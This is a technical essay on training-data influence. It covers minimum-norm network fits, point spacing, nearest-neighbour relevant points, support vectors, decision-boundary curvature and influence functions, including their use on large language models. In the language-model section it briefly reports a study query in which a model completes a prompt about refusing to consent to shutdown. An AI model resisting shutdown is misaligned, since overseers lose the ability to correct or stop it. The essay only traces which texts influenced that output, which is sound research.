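On a smooth curve these ties matter less. For example, when the data are x² at the inputs −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the minimum-norm fits give values from −0.02 to 0.01 at 0, where the true value is 0. The gap can be twice the join-the-dots gap, with the opposite sign, but it still shrinks in proportion to h². Hanin also proves a bound that doesn't need a second derivative. If the true function is never steeper than L and the inputs are evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, every minimum-norm fit to m points stays within 2L/m of the true function.

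It's less clear how closely ordinary training follows these rules. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent with a fading weight penalty reaches a minimum-norm fit, but leaves the question open. The join-the-dots fit has all its kinks at data points, but *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) found no kinks exactly at data points in the trained networks it examined. I would therefore treat Hanin's rules as describing how favouring small weights affects the fit in a simple case, and expect trained networks to differ from them in detail.

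### Where the points should go

Approximation theory also covers the reverse problem of where to put a limited number of points so that joining them with straight lines gives the most accurate curve. On an interval of width h, the gap formula gives a total squared error of about h⁵f″²/120. Berjón, Gallego and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications*, choose the widths so that every interval contributes the same error. The density of points, 1/h, is then proportional to |f″| to the power 2/5, so the points should be four times as dense where the second derivative is 32 times as large. Appella and colleagues use the same rule and trace the underlying principle to the mathematician Carl de Boor.

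The exponent depends on how we measure error. *Optimal polygonal L1 linearization and fast interpolation of nonlinear systems* (2013) minimises the absolute error instead, which makes |f″|h³ equal across intervals and gives an exponent of 1/3. The same 32-fold increase in curvature then requires points about 3.2 times as dense.

Deleting a point from a join-the-dots fit changes the curve by a triangle of height ½h²|f″| and base 2h, so the total squared change is h⁵f″²/6. The squared error on one interval is also proportional to h⁵f″², and the optimal spacing for squared error makes this quantity roughly equal across intervals. Every interior point then has about the same influence on the whole curve, despite varying curvature. With even spacing, a point where the second derivative is 32 times as large has about 1,000 times the influence by this measure. High influence in a curved region is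 therefore a sign that the data there are too sparse for the amount of bending.

How much better spacing helps depends on the function. Berjón and colleagues show that for smooth functions the typical error falls as 1/N² with N intervals under both even and optimal spacing, so optimal spacing reduces the error by a constant factor. That factor can be very large. For a function with one narrow, steep step, Appella and colleagues found squared errors several orders of magnitude lower with optimised points than with even ones. For x to the power 2/3, whose second derivative is infinite at zero, even spacing also makes the error fall more slowly as N grows. If eleven points on this curve between 0 and 1 are joined by straight lines, the best position for the second point is 0.007, compared with 0.1 under even spacing.

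Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such arrangements. Appella and colleagues trained networks with 16 hidden units on three functions and tracked the kinks. The kinks moved erratically, sometimes merged or left the range of the data, and showed no sign of clustering where the function changed fastest. A network can therefore have a large leave-one-out error in a curved region because it has too few kinks there, even if the neighbouring examples contain enough information to predict the label.

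Adaptive sampling applies the same idea one point at a time. *A multi-dimensional adaptive sampling algorithm and its application to Fermi surfaces* (Hoofwijk, 2019) modified a program that chooses where to run the next physics simulation, so that it favoured curved regions over steep ones. The expected absolute error was no greater than with the same number of evenly spaced points. In practice, the method did better than even spacing when curvature varied, and about as well or slightly worse when curvature was nearly constant.

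*Leveraging Local Variation in Data* (2021) reports that neural networks perform better on image, text and other tasks when the training data are concentrated where the target function is steep. This is weaker evidence for the role of curvature, because two points are enough to determine a straight line, however steep. Steep regions often have bends at their edges, so the effects of steepness and curvature are hard to separate.

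### Noise that looks like curvature

So far the labels have been exact. Suppose instead that each label has independent noise with standard deviation s. The gap between a label and the average of its two neighbours then has a noise variance of

s² + ¼s² + ¼s² = 1.5s²,

so its standard deviation is about 1.22s. The noise doesn't depend on the spacing, but the part of the gap due to curvature shrinks as h². For x² with h = 0.1 and s = 0.1, curvature contributes 0.01 and noise typically contributes 0.12. The two are equal only when h is about 0.35. In a dense dataset, a point that surprises its neighbours is therefore more likely to have a noisy label than to sit on a sharp bend, and collecting more data strengthens this conclusion.

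Averaging over more neighbours helps only a little, because it can reduce the noise in the prediction but not the noise in the point's own label. The standard deviation of the gap therefore never falls below s. The signs of the gaps across several points are more informative. A smooth bend produces a run of gaps with the same sign. With pure Gaussian noise on evenly spaced inputs, consecutive gaps have opposite signs about 73% of the time, because a label that is too high also makes its neighbours look too low.

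A network that fits noisy labels exactly can turn small disagreements into large errors. For example, suppose the minimum-norm network with penalised biases fits four points: label 0 at x = 0, label 1 at 0.01, label 1 at 0.11 and label 0 at 0.12. The lines through the first and last pairs have slopes of 100 and −100. Between the pairs, the network extends both lines until they meet at x = 0.06, where it predicts 6, although every label is 0 or 1. Deleting the example at x = 0 lowers this prediction to 1. The deleted example has an absolute leave-one-out error of only 1, but its influence at x = 0.06 is 5.

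Joshi and colleagues studied how such spikes affect error as the dataset grows, using randomly placed inputs and noisy labels. The average absolute error stays within a constant multiple of the noise level with high probability, but the average squared error grows without limit. The worst spikes occur next to extremely close points with different labels. With evenly spaced inputs, both errors stay bounded. The result concerns networks that fit every label exactly, and they note that balancing training error against the norm would avoid the problem.

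### Neighbours in many dimensions

The argument from neighbours relies on the neighbours being close, which becomes difficult when inputs have many dimensions. If n points are scattered at random in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average number of other points within distance r of a given point is roughly proportional to n × rᵈ, because a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to rᵈ. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour therefore shrinks only as n to the power −1/d.

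With a million points, and ignoring constants, the distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.000001 in one dimension, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. Halving the distance takes twice as much data in one dimension, about 1,000 times as much in ten, and about 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. At the larger of these distances, the Taylor expansion becomes unreliable, and even a moderately curved function can differ greatly between a point and its nearest neighbour.

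The number of neighbours matters as well as their distance. In one dimension, the slope cancels because there is a neighbour on each side. With only one neighbour, the slope doesn't cancel, so copying the neighbour's label gives an error of roughly the slope times the distance, even if the function is straight. To interpolate in d dimensions, we need at least d + 1 points around the input, like the three corners of a triangle in a plane. Hoofwijk's method divides the input space into such shapes, which is practical for a few dimensions but not for the thousands of pixel values in a photograph.

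These figures assume that the data fill the whole cube. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant d is closer to the number of ways in which they vary. Measuring distance in a network's features instead of in pixels can reduce the distance h to neighbours. It can also reduce the curvature f″, because the last layer of most networks is linear in those features.

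## Classification: which examples fix the decision boundary

A classifier only has to put each input on the correct side of its decision boundary, so an example deep inside its own class often has no influence on any predicted label. For nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, we can identify exactly which examples have no influence. With the cross-entropy loss that most neural networks use, an example deep inside its own class still has a small, nonzero influence.

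### Nearest neighbours

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs closest to an example form its Voronoi cell, and two neighbouring cells meet along a flat wall halfway between their examples. The decision boundary consists of the walls between cells of different classes.

Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls a training point relevant if removing it would change the label of some input. The relevant points are exactly those whose cells share a wall with a cell of another class. If the cells of a red point and a blue point share a wall, an input just on the red side has the red point as its nearest neighbour and the blue point as its second nearest, so removing the red point changes the input's label to blue. Conversely, if removing a point changes an input's label, that point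 was the nearest and the second nearest has another label, so their cells share a wall. Eppstein also proves that removing all the irrelevant points at once changes no label.

His algorithm finds the relevant points without constructing every cell, which can be very slow in many dimensions:

1. Join all the training points into one network, using straight lines between pairs of points and the smallest possible total length.
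2. Mark both ends of every line that joins two classes.
3. Pick a marked point and invert the points of all other classes around it. Each keeps its direction from the marked point, but its distance D becomes 1/D, so the nearest points end up furthest away.
4. Draw the smallest convex shape that contains the marked point and the inverted ones. Mark the original of every inverted point at a corner.
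5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each newly marked point until no new ones appear.

Flores-Velazco (2022) later proved in *Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* that the first two steps are unnecessary, because the inversions can start from any training point.

For example, let the red points be A = (−2, 0), B = (−3, 3) and C = (−8, 1), and let the blue points be their mirror images A′ = (2, 0), B′ = (3, 3) and C′ = (8, 1). The decision boundary is the vertical line x = 0. The network in step 1 has only one line between the classes, from A to A′, so step 2 marks A and A′. Inverting the blue points around A puts A′ at (0.25, 0), B′ at (0.15, 0.09) and C′ at (0.10, 0.01), measured from A. C′ then lies inside the triangle formed by A, A′ and B′, so B′ is relevant and C′ is not. By symmetry, B is relevant and C is not.

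All six points have a leave-one-out error of zero, since each one's nearest remaining neighbour has the same label. Yet removing A changes the predicted label at (−1, −1) from red to blue. Many boundaries classify all six points correctly, and the nearest-neighbour rule picks another of these when A is missing, much as a redundant point determined which of the tied minimum-norm networks was chosen.

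The relevant points aren't always the smallest set that gives the same boundary. In this example, A and A′ alone give the line x = 0. So do B and B′, and so do C and C′, even though neither C nor C′ is relevant. Rohrer and Weber (2023), in *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly*, show that the relevant points are the only smallest set if no three points lie on a line and no four lie on a circle. Without that condition, finding a smallest set is NP-complete in two or more dimensions, so there is probably no fast method for it. Measurements with continuous random noise almost always meet the condition, so the two sets coincide for most real data.

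The number of relevant points depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For smooth data and smooth boundaries, Eppstein suggests a deliberately informal estimate that about n to the power (d − 1)/d of n points in d dimensions are relevant. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 out of a million points in the plane, about 250,000 in ten dimensions and about 870,000 in a hundred. In high dimensions, almost every example may therefore lie next to the boundary, so considering only the boundary examples would exclude very few.

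### Support vectors

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With a kernel, the boundary is flat in a space of features and can be curved in the original inputs. The output is

f(x) = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b,

where each label y is 1 or −1 and training chooses the intercept b and the multipliers α, which can't be negative. The examples with positive multipliers are the support vectors. If the SVM separates the classes perfectly, every support vector lies exactly on the margin, where y times f(x) equals 1.

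Removing an example that isn't a support vector doesn't change the solution, as Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues (2002) note in *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines*. Training finds the smallest weights for which y times f(x) is at least 1 at every example. For an example beyond the margin, y times f(x) is greater than 1, so the same weights are still the smallest when that example's condition is dropped.

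For a support vector, the effect of removal depends on its multiplier and on how well the other support vectors can stand in for it. Write f for the full model and f₋ₚ for the model trained without support vector p. The span rule states that

yₚ × (f(xₚ) − f₋ₚ(xₚ)) = αₚSₚ².

Here Sₚ is the distance, in feature space, from support vector p to the nearest weighted combination of the other support vectors, with weights that sum to 1 and may be negative. If such a combination equals p exactly, then Sₚ = 0, and removing p does not change the model's prediction for p, however large p's multiplier is.

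The rule assumes that the removal doesn't change which of the other points are support vectors. In the following example of a linear SVM with four points, this assumption holds for some removals and fails for one. The boundary is again x = 0, and f(x) is the horizontal coordinate.

| Point | Label | Multiplier | Sₚ² | Output without the point, by the rule | True output without the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
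| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | −1 | 0 | – | −3 | −3 |

Removing (1, 1) tilts the boundary, and the output at that point falls from 1 to 0.2, as the rule predicts. Removing (−1, 0) moves the boundary less than the rule predicts, because (−3, 0), which has zero influence while (−1, 0) is present, then becomes a support vector.

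Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, acknowledge that the assumption fails in most cases, but report that the points violating it are usually few compared with the number of support vectors. They used the rule to predict test error on two tasks: separating the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 317 training examples at a time, and classifying a noisy breast-cancer dataset, with 200. The predictions almost matched the measured test error as they varied the SVM's settings. This is good evidence that the rule estimates the total number of leave-one-out errors well, but weaker evidence that it estimates the effect of any single example well, because mistakes in individual estimates could cancel in the total.

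The span rule is closely related to the kernel formula for leave-one-out error. Without an intercept, Sₚ² is 1 divided by the pth diagonal entry of the inverse kernel matrix of the support vectors. This equals the variance at support vector p in a noise-free Gaussian process conditioned on the other support vectors. Because the full model's output at a support vector equals its label, the left side of the rule is the size of the leave-one-out error, with a leverage of 1. An SVM therefore behaves like exact interpolation on its support vectors, and the other training examples have no effect.

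Sometimes every training example is a support vector, so none can be ignored. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) studies when this happens. The SVM is then identical to the smallest-norm function that fits all the labels exactly. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) compares two fits to 32 examples, one with 32 support vectors and the other with 18. It also notes that an SVM can still predict new data well when all its examples are support vectors, so good generalisation does not require a low share of influential examples.

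### Logistic loss and confident examples

Logistic regression and most neural classifiers have no cut-off like the SVM's margin. If a two-class model's raw output, the logit, is defined to be positive when the model favours the correct class, the sigmoid function turns it into p, the probability of that class. As before, the size of an example's pull is 1 − p. For large positive logits, this is close to e^(−logit), so adding 1 to the logit divides the pull by about 2.7.

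| Logit | Probability of the correct class | Pull, 1 − p | Second derivative of the loss | Second derivative of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.096 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.045 | −0.041 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | −0.0066 |

An example's pull depends on both its distance from the boundary and which side it is on. Examples at logits of −3 and 3 are equally far from the boundary, but the misclassified one pulls 20 times as hard. This fits Cui's finding that, at a given distance from the boundary, the examples with high influence are misclassified ones.

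If a linear model can separate the classes, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, because scaling up weights that separate them always reduces it further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent then makes the weights grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps t, while their direction approaches that of the SVM. The support vectors dominate because the gradients from other examples shrink faster. Suppose the SVM's weights are scaled so that its support vectors have a margin of 1, and another example has a margin of 2. At step t, the support vectors contribute gradients of roughly 1/t and the other example contributes roughly 1/t², so after 1,000 steps its gradient is about a thousandth as large. Over training, the sum of the support vectors' gradients grows without limit, while the other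 example's sum stays finite and so matters less and less as the weights grow.

This convergence is extremely slow. The gap between the direction of the weights and that of the SVM shrinks roughly as 1/log t after t steps, so going from a million steps to a billion removes only about a third of it. Examples beyond the margin therefore still have some influence on any logistic model trained in practice. A fixed penalty on the weights also preserves these examples' influence, because the loss then has a finite minimum that is generally not the SVM solution.

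A similar result holds for many deep networks, namely homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) analyses these networks using the conditions for a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem, which is a solution that no small change improves to first order. At such a point, the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output at the training examples, and only examples exactly on the margin can have nonzero coefficients. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) uses this property to recover training examples from a network's weights, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to two other optimisers.

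*Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (2024) notes that examples off the margin have a coefficient of zero in this sum, but they may still influence a deep network. A zero coefficient guarantees zero influence only when the problem has a single solution, as the SVM's does, and a deep network can have many stationary points. If we remove an off-margin example, the old solution remains a stationary point, but the early steps of training change and may lead to a different one.

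In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) found experimentally that after long training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input became extremely small at many points far from the boundary, often zero to the computer's precision. The gradient with respect to the weights depends on the same gap, 1 − p, so it should shrink for the same reason.

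### Testing the idea on a straight boundary

The phrase "high-curvature regions shape decision boundaries" could refer to at least three second derivatives, two of which are in the table above. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is largest at the boundary. It measures how much an example adds to weight-space curvature, and so how much the example limits changes that other examples would make to its logit. The sigmoid's second derivative is a function curvature, and its magnitude is largest on either side of the boundary, at logits of about ±1.3.

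The third is the bending of the boundary itself. Let F be the difference between the scores of two classes, so that the boundary is the set of inputs where F is zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, define the curvature of the boundary in a direction v along it as

vᵀHv / (|v|² × |∇F|),

where H is the Hessian of F with respect to the input and ∇F is its gradient. For a circle of radius r in the plane, with F equal to the squared distance from the centre minus r², this gives 1/r. Multiplying F by ten makes the function ten times as steep and its second derivatives ten times as large, but the circle and its curvature remain the same.

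A training example can influence a decision boundary that has no curvature. The boundaries in the nearest-neighbour and SVM examples are both straight, so their curvature is zero everywhere, yet in each case the points closest to the line fix its position and the most distant ones have no influence. The linear SVM's output has no function curvature either, so function curvature can't explain the influence of its support vectors.

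Adding a sigmoid creates function curvature near the boundary, but where that curvature peaks depends on how confident the model is. Doubling the weights halves the distance between the boundary and the peaks without moving the boundary. On separable data, long training pushes the logits of the support vectors far past 1.3, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The examples that fix the boundary's position can therefore lie where function curvature is very low.

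The argument about neighbours still works if we apply it to the labels instead of the trained model. Suppose six evenly spaced examples have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A line between the labels of an example's two neighbours predicts the second and fifth labels exactly, but misses the third and fourth by 0.5. Only the third and fourth examples have neighbours with different labels, and only these two determine the boundary of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. An example is important to the boundary when the label changes across it, whether or not the boundary bends.

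It takes more examples to fix a curved boundary than a straight one. Each flat piece of a nearest-neighbour boundary lies halfway between two training points of different classes. One pair is enough for a straight line in the plane, but approximating a circle takes many pairs, and a closer approximation takes more. If the predicted probability curves but stays on one side of 50%, the curve does not change the number of examples needed, because the predicted class stays the same.

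### Labels that change often

The number of examples needed to fix a boundary also grows with the number of times the label changes. Suppose the classes alternate over t intervals in one dimension. Rohrer and Weber's analysis implies that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier needs at least t points, one in each interval, and at most 2(t − 1), one on each side of every label change.

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, prove a similar bound for classifiers that use the sign of a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on training examples, plus a constant. With k bumps, this sum can cross zero at most 2k times along any straight line. A classifier whose output must change sign 100 times along some line therefore needs at least 50 examples with nonzero weights, however many dimensions the input has.

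Their most extreme example is parity, which asks whether a string of d zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so every input's closest neighbours all have the opposite label. A classifier built from Gaussian bumps of equal width, each centred on a possible input, needs bumps on at least half of the possible inputs to get parity right everywhere, which means at least 524,288 bumps for 20 digits.

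The bound holds only if the bumps are centred on the inputs. Bengio and colleagues report that d + 1 bumps are enough if they can be centred anywhere. They also point out that parity is easy to learn for a method that favours short computer programs. Such a method could predict an unseen string from strings that look nothing like it, so that string's own label would add little. Frequent changes of label therefore imply many influential examples only for models that rely on nearby data. Whether a deep network relies on nearby data depends on the features it has learned, so we can't apply the bound to it directly.

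### How curved are the boundaries of deep networks?

Researchers have measured the decision boundaries of image classifiers directly, but without removing any training examples. Their results describe the shape of a boundary but not which examples determine its position.

Fawzi and colleagues examined two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the closest point on the decision boundary and measured the boundary's curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and different images shared many of the curved directions. The networks were also much more sensitive to noise in those shared directions. Projecting an adversarial perturbation (a small change designed to make the network misclassify an image) onto a subspace of 200 shared curved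 directions preserved about 60% of its length, compared with about 10% for the difference between two random images.

Classification appears to depend on the curved directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found that changing an image along the flat directions barely affected the network's class scores across a wide range of sizes, and argued that networks rely on the curved directions to recognise classes in general. Together, these results suggest that most of the pixel difference between two photographs has little effect on their predicted classes, which is another reason to define neighbours by features.

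Other studies describe the same kind of boundary as highly curved. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that a straight line between two images usually crosses the boundary only once, yet no flat surface could approximate the boundary well. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) calls the overall evidence mixed. The findings may conflict less than they seem to. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a boundary can be flat in 95% of directions and still bend in more than 150. A single crossing is also weak evidence about curvature, because a line can pass once through a surface of almost any shape.

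The most recent measurements indicate that the boundary's curvature depends on where it is measured and on how the network was trained. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derived a new way to measure curvature, checked it on simple surfaces, and concluded that earlier methods were inaccurate. They applied it to 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary had lower average curvature between two ordinary test images than between a test image and an adversarial one. Near images, the boundaries of normally trained networks tended to bow away from the image, which agrees with the asymmetry Fawzi and colleagues found. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training data, made the boundary flatter in both places and moved it further from the images. The training method affected curvature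 and distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

Burfitt and colleagues measured the size of the boundary instead of its curvature. They estimated it from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, which grows when the boundary has more folds. When they varied the amount of dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, a smaller boundary went with higher accuracy in convolutional networks. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets.

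## Weight-space curvature: influence functions and flat directions

An influence function uses gradients and the curvature of the average training loss to estimate the effect of removing a training example, without retraining the model. For a gradient of a given size, the estimate is largest when the gradient points in a direction of low curvature, because moving the weights in that direction barely raises the average loss on the other examples. In deep networks, the estimates often match retraining poorly, but the same reasoning about curvature helps explain where networks store memorised examples.

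### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best weights move by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ*) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R at θ*. The slope ∇R(θ*) is zero, and terms containing both ε and Δ are small enough to ignore, which leaves

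Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To find the effect on a query q, the example whose prediction interests us, we multiply this move by the gradient of the query's loss:

loss on q without z − loss on q with z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The right-hand side is the influence function, and a positive value means that z helps with q. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to modern machine learning. Its main attraction is that it takes little compute, because we calculate H⁻¹∇L(q) once per query and then need only a gradient and a dot product for each training example.

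The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that the effect of removing an example is a scaled-up version of the effect of reweighting it slightly. The last assumption makes the estimate too small for examples with high leverage.

### A steep direction and a flat one

Consider a model with two weights and 1,000 training examples. The Hessian of its average loss has an eigenvalue of 100 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction, so the loss curves sharply along the first weight and is nearly flat along the second.

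| Gradient of the removed example | Distance the weights move | Effect on a query with gradient (1, 0) | Effect on a query with gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), steep direction | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| (0, 1), flat direction | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The two gradients have equal length, but the weights move 1,000 times further along the flat direction. As the weights move away from the minimum, the average loss pushes them back with a force equal to the curvature times the distance. The weights stop where this force balances the example's pull, which happens much further from the minimum in the flat direction because the curvature is lower. The zeros in the table show that even a large move along the flat direction has no effect on a query whose gradient has no component there.

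Equal gradients are a convenient assumption, and real ones depend on the same examples that create the curvature. With squared error, and ignoring the bending of the network's own output, H is the average over examples of JJᵀ, where J is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights. The leverage of an example is then JᵀH⁻¹J/n. Suppose k examples use a certain direction, each with a squared gradient of c along it, and no other example uses it at all. The average curvature is kc/n, so each of the k examples has a leverage of

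c / (n × kc/n) = 1/k.

The size of the gradients cancels, so leverage depends only on how many examples share the direction. An average curvature of 0.1 among 1,000 examples could come from one example with a squared gradient of 100, whose leverage would be 1, or from all 1,000 examples with squared gradients of 0.1, each with a leverage of 0.001. Low average curvature therefore indicates high influence when few other examples constrain the direction, but not when every example uses it weakly.

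Real networks have many directions with zero curvature, where the formula would divide by zero. A network that hasn't reached a minimum can also have negative eigenvalues, which reverse the predicted move along their directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, a damping of 0.1 halves the estimate for the flat direction and leaves the steep one almost unchanged. With a damping of 1, the estimated move is about 92 times larger along the flat direction than along the steep one, compared with 1,000 times without damping.

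Damping therefore reduces the estimates most in the directions where a single example can matter most, and there is no agreed value for it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested a wide range of values for tracing facts to training sentences and got the best results with 0.01 times the mean eigenvalue of each part of the network. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for these methods, used 0.1 times the mean in its benchmark. Differences in damping can easily make comparisons misleading. Koh and Liang reported that one way of solving for H⁻¹∇L(q) was more accurate than another, but later researchers found that the difference arose because the software damped the two differently.

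### Neighbours in gradient space

Neighbours in nearest-neighbour and kernel models are examples with similar inputs, whereas neighbours for an influence function are examples with similar gradients after multiplication by the inverse Hessian. This multiplication stretches the gradients' components along flat directions and shrinks those along steep ones.

We can see what makes two gradients similar by looking at one layer of a network. Let a be the layer's input for some example, and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the matrix baᵀ. For two examples, the dot product of these gradients is

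(a · a′) × (b · b′).

Two examples are close neighbours in this layer if they have similar features and the same change in output would lower both losses. If the features are similar but the required changes are opposite, the inner product of their gradients is negative, and training on either example makes the model worse on the other. Examples with unrelated features have little effect on each other in this layer, whatever their labels.

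Koh and Liang demonstrated the difference between this kind of neighbour and the ordinary kind. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7. The full formula identified many 7s as harmful, because they were very different from the test image by the model's measure of similarity. They also compared two classifiers of dogs and fish. For a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, influence fell with pixel distance from the test image, to almost nothing for distant images. For a pretrained network in which only the last layer could change, pixel distance predicted influence much less well. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs.

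### Which texts influence a language model

A language model's Hessian is too large to write down. A single layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its Hessian has 256 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces this matrix with two matrices of 16 million entries each: A, the average of aaᵀ, and G, the average of bbᵀ. K-FAC treats different layers as unrelated, and it treats a and b as independent within a layer. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one.

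Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a few texts had much higher influence than the rest, and that the tail of the influence distribution roughly followed a power law. But the total influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of them. What counted as a neighbour changed with the size of the model. For the query about refusing to consent to shutdown, the 20 most influential texts for a model with 810 million weights shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. The top texts for the largest model shared few words with the query but had related themes of survival and farewell.

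Even in the largest models, a training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to almost zero. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data and measured influence through only one type of layer, so they probably missed some texts with even higher scores.

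These scores are estimates, and a text can score highly for a reason unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this in small language models. They took a grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive pronoun in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model with the sentences that contain it and another without them. For test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, they checked whether training sentences with the pattern were among the ten most influential. To isolate the pattern, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect version of it.

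The success rate depended heavily on the pattern. The best method found relevant sentences up to 86% of the time for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% of the time for reflexives, where a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as which country a city belongs to, the best rates were 35% and 26% in two models. Many of the other high-scoring texts were still related to the query, as "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top texts for facts mentioned only one of the two relevant names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method rescales all gradients to the same length.

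K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods in this test, and plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was the weakest. This is some evidence that the inverse Hessian helps identify relevant examples. But removing a text that looks relevant may have little effect on the model, so we also need to compare the methods' results with those of retraining without the text.

### What the formula estimates in a deep network

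Early comparisons with retraining were encouraging. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the true changes in loss for logistic regression on handwritten digits. The correlation was 0.86 for a convolutional network, but it had only 2,616 weights, and they retrained it from its already trained weights instead of from scratch.

Later results were much worse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, recount that Basu and colleagues had found influence estimates for deep networks to be "fragile" and often wrong. Bae and colleagues reproduced the problem and separated it into five parts:

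- Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights, and the formula describes only the area around the trained weights.
- Damping penalises movement away from those weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if no example is missing.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
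- The software solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula instead gives a good estimate of how the trained model would change if we raised the loss on one example while keeping the model's other predictions and its weights close to their current values. For a small fully connected network, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with this change and 0.03 with the effect of actual retraining. For logistic regression, the correlation with retraining was 0.999.

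Three ways of calculating the effect of removing an isolated example can give very different answers. Suppose only one training example uses a certain weight, which starts at zero, has no penalty, and adds directly to the example's logit. Training stops when the probability of the correct class reaches 0.999, at a logit of 6.9. Retraining from scratch without the example leaves the weight at zero, so the logit falls by 6.9. An auditor who wants to know what the model would have been like without the example needs this answer. If we instead delete the example and continue training from the trained weights, nothing changes the weight, so the logit stays the same. The influence function, without damping, predicts a fall of about 1, because it divides the size of the example's gradient, 0.001, by the curvature the example contributes, which is almost exactly as small.

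The low correlations may also exaggerate the failure. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and retrained once for each. As we saw earlier, the difference between a single pair of trained networks can be mostly unrelated to the missing example, and no formula can predict the unrelated part.

### Many runs, and many moments in one run

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* accounts for the randomness of training by defining influence in terms of how the distribution of a model's outputs, over many training runs, depends on the data. An example can then be influential because it makes the outputs vary more from run to run, even if their average stays the same. The paper also gives a new justification for the influence function by deriving it as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in an example's weight through every step of training.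 This derivation does not assume that the loss is convex.

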